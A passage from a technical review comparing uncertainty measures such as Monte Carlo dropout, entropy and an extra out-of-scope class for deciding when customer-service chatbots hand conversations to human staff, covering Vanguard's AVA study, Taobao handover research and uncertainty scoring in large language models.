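With 1,000 escalation questions, dropout had a higher F1 than entropy, 0.751 against 0.671. But the team learned the dropout thresholds on a smaller set, with 1,500 in-scope questions instead of about 3,600, so escalation questions made up 40% of the dropout set and only about 22% of the entropy set. A larger share of escalation questions favors a stricter threshold, and strict thresholds did well in a test where 82% of the questions were for escalation. When the shares were nearly equal, at 57% for dropout (2,000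 escalation questions) and 58% for entropy (5,000), entropy had the higher F1, 0.794 against 0.754.

Comparing the methods where they accept the same share of in-scope questions is fairer. Entropy with 10,000 escalation questions and dropout with 2,000 both accepted about 83%. Of the 4,000 escalation questions in the test, entropy wrongly accepted 192 (4.8%) and dropout 322 (8.05%), a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Dropout did best relative to entropy when the team used only 100 escalation questions. That result fell between two of the entropy results, and an entropy cut-off between the two used for those results would probably have done about as well. A hundred passes therefore separated in-scope questions from escalation questions no better than a single pass did, and sometimes worse.

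The dropout thresholds were also unstable. The floor on the mean probability was 0.82 with 100 escalation questions, 0.67 with 1,000 and 0.79 with 2,000, but fell to 0.046 with 3,000. A floor that low lets AVA accept an intent to which the network assigns a very low probability, provided the passes agree. This probably explains why AVA answered 10% of the in-scope questions wrongly with 3,000 escalation questions, compared with 3% with 2,000. F1 doesn't reflect these errors because it counts any accepted in-scope question as a success, even if AVA assigns it the wrong intent.

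Some of the published figures conflict. For dropout with 100 escalation questions, Yu and colleagues report a precision of 90.7% and an F1 of 0.738. With a recall of 93.9%, that precision would give an F1 of about 0.92. The shares in the table imply that AVA accepted about 851 in-scope questions and 532 escalation questions, for a precision of about 61%, which is roughly consistent with the published F1. Judged only by the published precision figures, dropout would seem to have done far better than entropy.

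For dropout with 3,000 escalation questions, the printed precision of 63.7% is consistent with the F1 but not with the share of escalation questions caught, which implies a precision of about 72%. If that share is right, F1 should be about 0.78, which would be the highest for dropout but still below the best for entropy.

The precision figures for the dummy class fit a test with 4,526 in-scope questions, a fifth of the full set, rather than the stated 906. More in-scope questions automatically raise precision. With 906, the F1 for 5,000 escalation questions would fall from 0.967 to about 0.89, and the best F1 would be about 0.95, with 8,000 escalation questions. The dummy class would still clearly beat both thresholds.

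### How the mix of questions shapes the result

At dropout's best F1, precision was 68.9%, so nearly a third of the questions AVA accepted should have gone to an expert. That share depends on the test having more than four escalation questions for every in-scope one. If only 10% of the agents' questions needed escalation, AVA would accept 749 of the 900 in-scope questions in every 1,000 and 8 of the other 100, so with the same thresholds its precision would be about 99%.

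The mix also changes which threshold is best. The next table gives the total penalty per 1,000 questions, using the weights the team chose, which are 2 for an error, 1 for an escalation and 0 for a right answer. The number after each method is again the number of escalation questions used to learn the thresholds.

| Rule | Cost with the test mix (82% for escalation) | Cost with 10% for escalation |
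|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answer everything | 1,651 | 301 |
| Entropy, 1,000 | 1,008 | 237 |
| Entropy, 10,000 | 892 | 286 |
| Dropout, 100 | 955 | 267 |
| Dropout, 1,000 | 923 | 310 |
| Dropout, 2,000 | 923 | 313 |

With the test set's mix of questions, the strictest entropy cut-off has the lowest cost of these rules. If 10% of questions needed escalation, the loosest entropy cut-off would have the lowest cost, although it had the lowest F1 in the study. The dropout thresholds with the highest F1 would then cost slightly more than never escalating, because they would send 151 in-scope questions to the experts to catch 92 that belonged there.

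Yu and colleagues report that the entropy cut-off needs more than 5,000 escalation questions to settle, but in their results it kept falling, from 1.13 with 5,000 to 0.85 with 8,000 and 0.55 with 10,000. One would expect this if the cut-off depends on the mix of questions as well as their number. An operator can correct for the mix without collecting more data by estimating the share of real questions that need escalation, then weighting escalation and other questions in the loss to match.

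### Why Vanguard deployed entropy

Yu and colleagues say they chose entropy because its threshold was much easier to optimise. Their solver compared only one number per question with the threshold. For dropout, it had to check a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 381 intents, or about 1.3 million pairs for 3,500 questions. It became very slow with more than 10,000 questions, and the team never used more than 3,000 escalation questions to learn the dropout thresholds.

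This is a weak argument against dropout itself, because only two limits need choosing. One can try 100 values of each, count the errors for all 10,000 combinations and keep the best. The team ran such a search, but only to check the solver's best result. Better reasons to choose entropy are that it caught more escalation questions at the same level of acceptance and needed one pass per question instead of 100. The server could run about nine passes a second.

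They also suggest that dropout needs fewer escalation questions to learn its thresholds, because each question adds hundreds of constraints to the optimisation. But checking one question against 381 intents doesn't show how other questions will behave. A simpler explanation for dropout's early lead is that its dataset had a different mix of questions.

Yu and colleagues mention that one could average the dropout passes and apply a threshold to the entropy of the average, but they did not test this. Their comparison therefore changes both the score and the number of passes, so it does not show whether the extra passes would have improved the entropy score.

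The team rejected the dummy class despite its results because they doubted that it would recognise new kinds of question. The network learns what to escalate from examples, and the test examples came from the same collection as the training ones. If the team wrote many questions about investment philosophy, the network could learn to escalate those and still answer questions about a subject nobody had thought of. The entropy and dropout thresholds depend on the same invented questions, but only through one or two numbers, which leaves less room for overfitting.

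Larson and colleagues ran a harder test of the same idea. They put all the out-of-scope questions that people had written in response to a given prompt into the same part of the data, so the test questions came from prompts that weren't used in training. BERT's extra class then caught at most 59% of the out-of-scope questions, whereas AVA's caught 94.5% with 5,000 examples. AVA had many more examples, which may account for part of the gap, but adding examples of the wrong kind doesn't help. When Larson and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier to filter out out-of-scope questions, using 250 such questions and 14,750 sentences from Wikipedia, it caught only 40%.

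Outsiders can't run this harder test on AVA because Vanguard keeps its questions confidential. The code the team shared uses Larson and colleagues' questions instead. The study also reports no results from AVA's use in the company, such as how often it escalated or whether hold times fell.

### Vanguard's later assistants

Vanguard has since built other tools for its phone staff. *Impact of the AI revolution on retirement planning* (Caggiula, 2024) describes a pilot of "AI Crew Assistant", which finds relevant articles and tools during a call. *How Vanguard Worked with Pinecone to Boost Customer Support with Faster Calls* (Sefanov, 2025), a case study from a database supplier, describes "Agent Assist", built by the same analytics department that developed AVA. Agent Assist searches Vanguard's financial documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write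 an answer. According to the case study, combining keyword search with search by meaning improved the accuracy of the results by 12% over search by meaning alone. The case study doesn't mention an uncertainty score or a rule for escalation.

Kell (2025) reported in *How investment giant Vanguard's CIO is placing big tech bets today* that Vanguard was testing another chatbot with about 2,000 employees in December 2025. The chatbot answers client questions such as "What's my account balance?" in natural language. The company's chief information officer wanted to watch for hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements, and to stop the chatbot from giving financial advice. Unlike an intent classifier, which can pick the wrong item but only from a fixed list, a language model can invent an answer that appears in none of the company's documents.

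## Other dialogue systems and what deployed assistants use

Vanguard tested dropout directly on the decision to hand over to a human. Most other studies of uncertainty in dialogue systems test something else, such as whether a score detects unfamiliar questions or helps a system learn faster. The few that deal with handovers mostly use signals other than dropout, some of which come from the whole conversation instead of the latest message.

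### A symptom checker

In *Robust Intent Classification using Bayesian LSTM for Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (2022), Aftab, Gautam and colleagues describe a prototype that assigns a patient's message to one of 25 complaints, such as knee pain or blurry vision. Its intent classifier is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They trained it on 5,661 short descriptions of symptoms and tested it on 1,000 others. They ran each message through the classifier 100 times with a dropout rate of 70% and calculated the predictive entropy. Within each pass, they kept the same dropout mask for the whole sentence, as Gal does.

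The classifier labelled 99.4% of the test messages correctly, and their mean entropy was 0.098. For 1,000 questions on unrelated subjects, the mean was 2.025. The classifier labelled one of these, about a microwave warranty, as a skin issue with an entropy of 2.302. The gap between the means is large, but the test was easy, because patients are more likely to describe a symptom missing from the list than to ask about an unrelated subject. Aftab and colleagues give a similar example of someone asking a COVID symptom checker about diabetes, but they did not test such questions.

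They also did not calculate the entropy of a single ordinary pass, so the 100 passes may have contributed nothing. The test had only about six wrong answers, so it would be hard to tell whether high entropy marks errors on familiar subjects. They suggest that an uncertain chatbot could ask the patient to rephrase or hand over to a clinician, but they set no threshold and tested neither option. The study provides evidence about detecting unfamiliar messages, not about escalation.

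### Learning what to do next

In a restaurant-booking assistant, a component called the dialogue policy decides at each turn whether to ask a question, confirm a detail or make an offer. Engineers often train it by reinforcement learning, with a simulated user and a reward when the conversation succeeds. The common "ε-greedy" method tries a random action some of the time. An uncertainty estimate could instead direct the policy towards actions whose value is still unclear.

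Tegho, Budzianowski and Gašić (2017), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Efficient Neural Network-based Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, compared several such estimates in a system that recommends restaurants in Cambridge and chooses among 14 actions. The dropout networks made one random pass per turn and took the action with the highest score. Only Bayes-by-Backprop, a form of variational inference with a separate mean and variance for every weight, matched an established method based on Gaussian processes. The dropout networks learned no faster than an ε-greedy network, whether the dropout rate was fixed or learned.

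The ranking was similar when they trained the policies with errors in 15% of the simulated user's input and tested them with errors in 45%. The Gaussian process did best, Bayes-by-Backprop did nearly as well, and dropout did much worse. The results are averages of only three runs.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue Policy Learning*, had better results with dropout than Tegho and colleagues on a very similar restaurant task. They trained each policy on 10,000 simulated conversations and averaged 40 runs. In the last 2,000 conversations, an ordinary network succeeded 68.4% of the time and a dropout network with one pass per turn 70.9%. A network that made 32 passes per turn and took the action most of them chose succeeded 74.9% of the time. Tegho and colleagues did not test voting, but the two studies' single-pass results also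 differ, which suggests the benefit of dropout depends on details of the set-up.

In a second experiment, the policy could consult a teacher, a set of three hand-written rules that succeeded in 69.5% of conversations. To decide when it should, Chen and colleagues measured certainty as the share of the 32 passes whose top choice was the winning action. If 24 passes chose that action, the certainty is 0.75. This measure is one minus the variation ratio. They decided against using the variance of the passes because variance has no fixed scale and a threshold for it is hard to choose.

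To measure the harm done during learning, they added up the shortfall in the success rate whenever it was below the rule-based teacher's. The total is roughly the number of extra conversations that failed because the policy was still worse than the teacher. It was 258 for the voting network without a teacher, 19 with one, and 49 when the teacher simply handled the first 500 conversations. Some of the difference between 49 and 19 may be due to extra rewards that the policy received for agreeing with the teacher.

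Chen and colleagues averaged the certainty over many recent conversations and had the system consult the teacher less often as the average rose. Within any one conversation, the chance of consulting the teacher was the same at every turn, however divided the votes were. A company could use such an average to decide when a new chatbot needs less supervision, but not to decide which conversations to escalate, because it would not identify the customers who need help.

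### Tracking what the user wants

Before the policy can act, a belief tracker has to estimate what the user wants, for example a probability of 0.8 for a hotel in the centre of town. In *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking and the Effects on Dialogue Policy*, van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of giving the policy the tracker's uncertainty. Instead of dropout, they used an ensemble of ten trackers trained on different random subsets of the data. They then distilled the ensemble into one network, because it took 768 milliseconds per turn, compared with 78 for a single tracker. One version of the distilled network also reproduces the disagreement between the ten trackers, so mutual information can be computed from its output.

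On a standard collection of conversations, these trackers got every detail right in only about half of the turns, so the policy often acts on a mistaken belief. In a trial with 380 people, van Niekerk and colleagues gave one policy only the tracker's best guesses and gave another its uncertainty as well. The trial tested six systems, each in about 550 conversations.

| Tracker | Uncertainty the policy could see | Success without it | Success with it |
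|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Probability of the best guess | 49.0% | 67.1% |
| Distilled, without disagreement | Probability and entropy | 64.1% | 68.3% |
| Distilled, with disagreement | Probability and mutual information | 66.3% | 71.6% |

The largest gain, 18 percentage points, came from the simplest signal, which needs only one network and one pass. The trial does not isolate the value of mutual information, because no policy for the third tracker used the probability alone. In tests with a simulated user, that tracker's success rate was 84.1% with the probability alone and 85.2% with mutual information added.

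None of these policies could transfer a conversation to a person, but their success suggests that an assistant can resolve some of its uncertainty itself, presumably by checking a detail with the user. An assistant that handed over at the first message above a fixed uncertainty threshold would escalate some conversations needlessly.

### Filtering earlier answers

Research on conversational question answering compares dropout and the softmax probability more directly. In this task, a system answers a series of questions about a passage. A question such as "What made this so successful?" depends on the previous answers, so one error can cause others. In *Realistic Conversational Question Answering with Answer Selection based on Calibrated Confidence*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2023) removed unreliable answers from the conversation history before the system read the next question.

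To decide which answers to remove, they tried two scores, the top softmax probability and the entropy of the average of several dropout passes. The table gives F1, which here measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. QuAC and CoQA are public datasets, and RoBERTa is a pretrained language network similar to BERT.

| Dataset and network | All earlier answers kept | Softmax filter | Dropout filter | Correct earlier answers supplied |
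|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC, BERT | 55.8 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| QuAC, RoBERTa | 61.5 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 65.1 |
| CoQA, BERT | 71.3 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| CoQA, RoBERTa | 75.4 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 77.6 |

Dropout was slightly better than the softmax probabilities with BERT and slightly worse with RoBERTa. Combining the two scores made little difference, because both mostly marked the same answers as reliable. The softmax probabilities were already well calibrated on QuAC, whereas Jeong and colleagues had to rescale the dropout scores to match the error rate. Like most of the image studies, this one gives little reason to run the extra passes.

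The experiment tested error detection, where a false alarm does less harm than in escalation because it takes up nobody's time. But it can still matter. In one conversation, the filter removed a correct answer to "What else did they do?", and the system gave the same answer when the question came up again.

### Handing uncertain turns to staff

In *Incremental Learning from Scratch for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested handover to a human in a customer-service system that chooses its replies from a list. When the system is too uncertain, an employee picks or writes the reply, and the system learns from it. To estimate its uncertainty, the system scores the possible replies 50 times, each time adding different random noise to its internal summary of the conversation. The amount of noise depends on the conversation. The repeated scoring is similar to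 Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated passes with different dropout masks.

An employee takes over if the average disagreement between the 50 results and their mean is above 0.3, or if the best reply's average probability is below 0.3. Wang and colleagues added the second condition because a network at the start of training gives every reply nearly the same probability in every run, so the results agree even though the network has learned almost nothing.

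They generated the conversations from templates and divided them into five collections of increasing variety. In the hardest test, they trained on the simplest collection, which covers products, payment and delivery, and tested on the most varied, which adds faults, returns and emotional remarks. The last column of the table combines the two before it.

| System | Turns handed to staff | Accuracy on the turns it answered | Wrong answers per 100 turns |
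|---|---|---|---|
| Best system without handover | 0% | 50.5% | 49.5 |
| Handover, no learning during the test | 42.0% | 78.6% | 12.4 |
| Handover, learning from staff during the test | 79.4% | 98.1% | 0.4 |

The system reached 98.1% accuracy by answering only a fifth of the turns. By the cost rule, the version that learns is better than the version that doesn't only if a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as a handover. Wang and colleagues suspect that the system lost some of its original training as it learned to handle new requests, and so needed help with both old and new ones.

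The system did better when it started with no training and learned only from the turns it handed over. It needed staff for 0.3% of the test turns in the simplest collection and 24.1% in the most varied, and nearly all its own answers were right. Real customers phrase things in more ways than templates cover, so a company would probably need staff more often. The study did not compare the system with a softmax threshold on the same network, so it does not show that the 50 samples were necessary.

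### Conversations that go wrong gradually

All of these scores measure whether the system is sure of its current answer or action, but a customer can have a bad conversation even if the chatbot is sure every time. *Time to Transfer* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. A customer asks about buying three items under a special offer, and the chatbot refers to the product page. The customer asks about the offer again and gets a long text about various promotions. The customer then doesn't understand how to place an order, and finally asks whether any human is there.

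The questions are fairly clear, so an intent classifier might classify each one with high probability on every dropout pass. The warning signs are the repeated question and the unhelpful replies, which one can see only by comparing messages.

Liu and colleagues trained a network to recognise such signs from labelled conversations. It marks each message, from the customer or the chatbot, as "normal" or "transferable", in four steps:

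1. It encodes the message, including its length, grammar and rare words, which may make it hard to understand. It adds a mood score from a separate sentiment program.
2. It compares the message with every earlier one, so that it can detect repetition.
3. It passes the result to a recurrent network, which carries information forward from the rest of the conversation.
4. A softmax gives the probability that the chatbot should hand over at this point.

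The network uses no later messages, so it could run during a live chat. Its inputs do not include the chatbot's uncertainty, although a company could easily add it.

Five experts labelled 3,500 conversations about clothing and 4,000 about makeup. They marked a message as transferable if the customer asked for a person, received an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion, or if either side repeated itself. About 19% of the messages were marked transferable, but 92% of the clothing conversations and 94% of the makeup ones contained at least one. A chatbot that handed over at the first such message would therefore escalate nearly every conversation, which few companies have the staff to handle. The labels show when a person would help but don't account for the cost of providing one.

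Ordinary F1 counts a handover one message too early as a complete error. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a more tolerant measure, called Golden Transfer within Tolerance. In its simplest form, a predicted handover that is k messages away from the nearest labelled one scores

exp(−k²/(2T²))

where T is the tolerance. A handover one message away scores 0.61 for T = 1, 0.88 for T = 2 and 0.95 for T = 3. Another setting, λ, makes lateness cost more than earliness, or the reverse. With T = 2 and λ = 0.5, a handover one message late scores 0.78 and one that is one message early scores 0.92. A conversation's score is the average over its predicted handovers. It is zero if the network predicts a handover where the experts marked none, or misses every one they marked.

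The measure has a practical flaw. If the experts marked the third and twelfth messages, a network that predicts only the twelfth gets a perfect score, even though the customer should have reached a person nine messages earlier.

The table shows F1 for the transferable label and the tolerant score with T = 2 and λ = 0, both as percentages.

| Method | F1, clothing | F1, makeup | Tolerant score, clothing | Tolerant score, makeup |
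|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, each message alone | 56.0 | 57.0 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Rival with the highest F1, using context | 61.8 | 62.1 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| Full method | 67.2 | 69.3 | 81.3 | 79.6 |
| Full method without mood | 66.1 | 65.6 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Full method without comparing messages | 63.7 | 63.8 | 75.9 | 76.2 |

BERT, which read each message alone, had the lowest tolerant score of all the methods tested, although it also differs from the others in design. Removing the comparison with earlier messages reduced performance more than removing the mood score. Repetition was therefore a more useful signal than mood in these conversations, or at least more useful than this particular program's mood score.

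Applying dropout to a whole conversation would not necessarily solve the problem. *I Beg to Differ* (2021), a study of online disputes, made 30 dropout passes as more of each conversation became available. On average, across disputes that people resolved and disputes that got worse, the uncertainty rose at first, perhaps because the second comment introduced an opposing view, and then fell steadily as the network received more text. A customer could therefore be very unhappy late in a conversation even when the uncertainty score is low.

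### Handovers on Taobao

Alibaba, which owns Taobao, later tested an assistant that monitors its own limits and the customer's mood. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment from August 2024. The assistant uses a large language model to talk to customers and carry out tasks. It handled only standard requests, which made up less than 10% of all chats. The company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the assistant alongside their other chats, while another 345 handled all their chats themselves. On September 1, Alibaba extended the system to all workers.

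Supervisors could take over a chat whenever they saw fit. Because they couldn't watch everything, monitoring software also alerted them when a request was beyond the assistant's abilities or when a customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. The table covers the 11,069 chats the assistant started. The changes are relative to similar chats that people handled from the beginning. Repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

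| Reason for handover | Share of chats | Change in duration | Change in rating, out of 5 | Change in repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the assistant | 44.1% | +19.1% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Worker's own decision | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points, weak evidence |
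| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | Not significant |

When the assistant reached its limits, a handover took extra time but left customers about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start. Handovers prompted by frustration went much worse. They tended to come late in the chat, and the workers who took over replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention is essential, because workers put in less effort once a conversation seems beyond repair.

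This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Alibaba assigned workers at random but didn't randomize the timing of handovers. The software picked out chats in which customers had become frustrated, while the matched chats included customers who were content. So some of the difference in ratings would probably remain even if every frustrated customer had reached a person sooner.

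A company can't take a lack of escalations as a sign that customers are happy. In the chats with no handover, where neither the software nor the supervisor intervened, customers came back no more often than usual, but their ratings were 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the assistant's style of communication.

The assistant dates from 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. A current assistant would probably reach the limits of its abilities in fewer than 44% of such chats, but it isn't clear that frustration would be easier to detect early enough.

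### Signals in newer assistants

An assistant built on a language model doesn't need an intent classifier, so it may have no list of request probabilities to apply a threshold to. One alternative is to let the model request a person by calling a function, a command that other software carries out. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes such a design. The model signals that it is abstaining and gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a lack of authority. The software records this and escalates the case to a suitable person.

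The categories are useful because they separate doubt about the answer from matters that the assistant has no authority to decide. But the model has to detect that it may be wrong before it can call the function, so if it is confidently wrong, it will probably answer instead.

The same protocol also lets an assistant ask an employee a single question and then continue the conversation itself. In its example, a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one, and the assistant asks an employee how to proceed. If nobody replies in time, it uses a default answer. Such questions could considerably change the best threshold for involving an employee. Suppose that a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a full handover, and a quick question is a fifth as bad as one. If the employee's reply is always right, the assistant should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 0.98,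 compared with 0.9 for a full handover. The default would need to be harmless, since the assistant uses it when it is unsure and no employee has replied.

In the customer-service assistant described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), signals from the current message can trigger a proposal to hand over, but fixed rules determine whether the handover goes ahead. The rules use counts, kept across turns, of clarifying questions and requests for a person. These counts reset when the customer changes the subject, so that old failures don't affect a new request. For instance, a company could allow one clarifying question and escalate if the next answer is still unclear. This is a simple way to catch repeated failure, and an employee can see afterwards why the handover happened. However, rules that are too strict will block a customer who has plainly asked for a person.

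*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a language-model assistant that questions distressed customers and directs them to the right help. In tests, more than 90% of its handovers were appropriate, and it made more than 90% of those that were needed. At least some of the test scenarios were invented, so real customers may be harder to assess. Automated judgements of the conversations agreed with human ratings 76–92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% on subjective ones such as empathy and frustration. A company that hands over conversations when customers seem frustrated should therefore check its frustration detector against its own employees' judgement.

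Commercial platforms also try to make handovers easier for the employee. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio can transfer the conversation history and relevant data to the employee, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full history when it escalates an email conversation. If these features save the employee reading time, they would justify escalating more often. The documentation for Copilot Studio doesn't describe any test of whether the employee has understood the problem.

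Neither these product descriptions nor the overview of Taobao's handover process mentions Monte Carlo dropout. They mainly describe what triggers a handover or what information the employee receives, with little detail about how the software calculates uncertainty. They therefore document no deployed assistant that uses dropout to decide when to escalate, but they don't rule one out. The term "confidence score" in a vendor's description is not evidence of dropout by itself, because the score could come from a softmax, a separate classifier or the language model's own estimate.

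## Dropout at test time in large language models

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. An intent classifier makes only one such choice per message. An answer of 150 tokens takes 150 choices, and the operator needs one score for the whole answer to decide whether to escalate.

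### Scoring a written answer

The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.36 and an answer of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.006. Many scores therefore use the average log probability per token.

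Differences in wording can also inflate the measured uncertainty. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer in different tokens. Suppose a model gives each of these a probability of 0.45 and gives "15 cents" 0.10. The entropy is 0.95 if every wording counts separately, but 0.33 if the first two count as one answer. An operator needs the lower figure, because customers don't care how the assistant writes the amount.

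To apply MC dropout to text, a language model can generate a new answer under each dropout mask for comparison, or generate one answer with dropout off and then compute that answer's probability under each mask. Rescoring one answer is faster because the model can process all its tokens in parallel, but it doesn't show what else the model might have written. With either method, the mask should stay the same throughout an answer, as in Gal's recurrent networks.

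Generating ten answers with dropout also takes more computation than ordinary sampling. In ordinary sampling, the model processes the prompt once and reuses the intermediate results for every answer. Each dropout mask changes those results, so the model has to process the prompt ten times. Suppose the prompt contains the conversation and some company documents, totaling 3,000 tokens, and each answer has 150 tokens. Ordinary sampling processes 3,000 + 10 × 150 = 4,500 tokens, while dropout processes 10 × 3,150 = 31,500.

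### Why large models do without dropout

Dropout rates in language models have fallen. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) write in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that the developers of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a rate of 0.1, while those of newer open models such as LLaMA don't report using any. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) say that many popular large language models don't include dropout, and they rule out its Bayesian use for that reason.

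Developers of large language models stopped using dropout because their models rarely overfit. A network overfits mainly when it sees the same examples many times, since it gains little from memorising a sentence it will never see again. Developers have so much text that they run out of computing power before they run out of data, and *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that even the largest and most expensive models typically go through their training text no more than once. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already suggested a dropout rate of zero for the first pass through the data, rising with each repetition.

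Liu, Bauer and Manning trained BERT and two small Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion weights, at dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They also tried using dropout only in the first 35% of training. The models trained without dropout were better at predicting text, recognising grammatical sentences and, after further training, answering questions. Today's assistants are far larger, but the result agrees with their developers' practice of training without dropout.

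The same study gives a reason to expect problems from adding dropout after training. Models trained without dropout were easier to edit, meaning that an engineer could more reliably change their answers to factual questions. Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that dropout training makes a network store several copies of each fact. If a model has fewer copies, switching off random units is more likely to remove a fact altogether.

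### Switching it on afterwards

Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires training with dropout. A model trained without it has a keep probability of 1, so its approximate posterior is a single point. Setting the dropout rate to 0.1 at test time produces a distribution that was not fitted to any data.

Unlike ordinary training, dropout training also penalises spread on the training examples. Suppose two units contribute 50 and −47 to an output that should be 3. Ordinary training does not penalise this, but at a dropout rate of 0.1 the standard deviation between masks is about 21, even for a familiar input. If each unit contributed 1.5 instead, the standard deviation would be about 0.6. A large spread may therefore mean only that the network relies on units that cancel each other out.

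Fine-tuning can restore part of the derivation. It usually makes several passes over a small dataset, and Liu, Bauer and Manning used dropout for it even in models that had none before. A bank that fine-tunes an open model with dropout has some claim to be doing approximate inference over the weights it trains, but not over those it leaves fixed. Users of a closed model can't do any of this, because they can't switch off units. They can only send text to the developer's servers and get back text, sometimes with token probabilities.

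Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, force dropout on anyway while training a small "student" model to match the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". They want the student to ignore the teacher when the teacher is unreliable. For each batch of text, they switch on all the dropout layers and set the rate to 0.1 in the attention layers, where the model combines information from different tokens. They then make a few random passes, calculate the mutual information at every token and average it over the text to get a score. They skip the batch if the teacher's score is high compared with its own recent scores and the student's is low compared with its own.

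A test of whether the score worked in models supplied with dropout disabled used 500 texts and two teachers, GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B, with three passes each. Every text had a mutual information above zero, and the top token's probability moved by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. But almost any random disturbance would make mutual information positive and shift the probabilities. GPT-2 is also a poor test case, because its developers trained it with dropout.

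There is little evidence that the score identified the teacher's mistakes. A language model graded one teacher's factual accuracy at 25.2 out of 100 where the skipping rule applied and 28.6 elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sengupta and colleagues don't claim that the rule identifies false statements.

The effect of skipping batches depended on the training loss. With the loss that Sengupta and colleagues designed, skipping raised all five students' average overlap with reference answers, by 0.5 to 2.9 points out of 100. With the standard loss, it lowered the average for all five, by up to 3.9 points. Three dropout passes lengthened training by 42% on instruction-following data and by 106% to 170% on chat, code and mathematics. Sengupta and colleagues suggest single-pass entropy as a cheaper substitute, but all their reported results use dropout, so it is unclear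 whether the extra passes were necessary.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses dropout to produce training data for a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers. Dropout makes the model artificially uncertain, and the probe learns to recognise that uncertainty. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, an eight-billion-weight Llama model got only 24.7% right. The probe was scored by AUROC, another name for the AUC used in the eye studies, which here measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Guessing scores 0.5. When the probe was applied before the model answered, it scored 0.592 with dropout in the attention layers and 0.449 with dropout in the layers that build the hidden state. The choice of layers evidently matters a great deal, and an engineer can't use the Bayesian argument to make that choice for a model trained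 without dropout.

### What dropout does to accuracy

In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) ran 100 dropout passes on each of 19 language models, including BERT and GPT-2. The models were small, with 4 million to 355 million weights. Caiado and Hahsler fine-tuned them to judge whether an answer or the continuation of a story was correct, and tested them on 200 examples. At a rate of 0.1, dropout reduced the accuracy of ten models. The worst affected, a RoBERTa model already specialised in answering questions, fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is no better than guessing.

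Only a few of the losses in these ten models were severe, though Caiado and Hahsler describe them all that way. The fifth-largest was 4.4 percentage points. Their averages imply a fall of about 1.4 points across all 19 models, so on average the 14 models outside the worst five must have done about two points better with dropout. With 200 test examples, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

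The paper also concludes that dropout harms memory much more than reasoning. But the reasoning questions had two possible answers each, and the models scored only 50.8% on them without dropout. This was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so dropout could hardly lower their accuracy.

Caiado and Hahsler's study is less relevant to escalation than its title suggests. They scored each pass separately, whereas MC dropout averages the passes before choosing an answer. They measured spread as the variation in accuracy from pass to pass, and an operator can't use that to identify which questions the model is likely to get wrong.

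### Sampling words and dropping units

Most uncertainty scores for language models use the randomness of word choice instead of dropout masks. When a setting called the temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. The weights stay the same, so the samples show how one trained model distributes its probability. Dropping units changes the weights, which shows how much the answer depends on them.

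Dropout masks and ordinary sampling can give different results for the same question. Suppose a customer asks about the fee for a transfer abroad, and the model gives "£5" a probability of 0.98. Ten ordinary samples will probably all agree, even if a third of the dropout masks would make the model answer "£15". For the ambiguous message about changing a card, every masked network might slightly favour the same reading. All the masks would then produce the same answer at a temperature of zero, while ordinary sampling would produce both readings.

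Liu, Pourreza and colleagues compared uncertainty from word sampling with uncertainty from noise inside the model on 1,319 school mathematics problems, using Llama-2-7B. They used random noise instead of dropout, adding small random numbers to the outputs of units in the upper layers and keeping them the same throughout each answer. They scored each problem by the entropy of ten final answers, once with word sampling alone and once with this noise alone. The correlation between the two scores was 0.58, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

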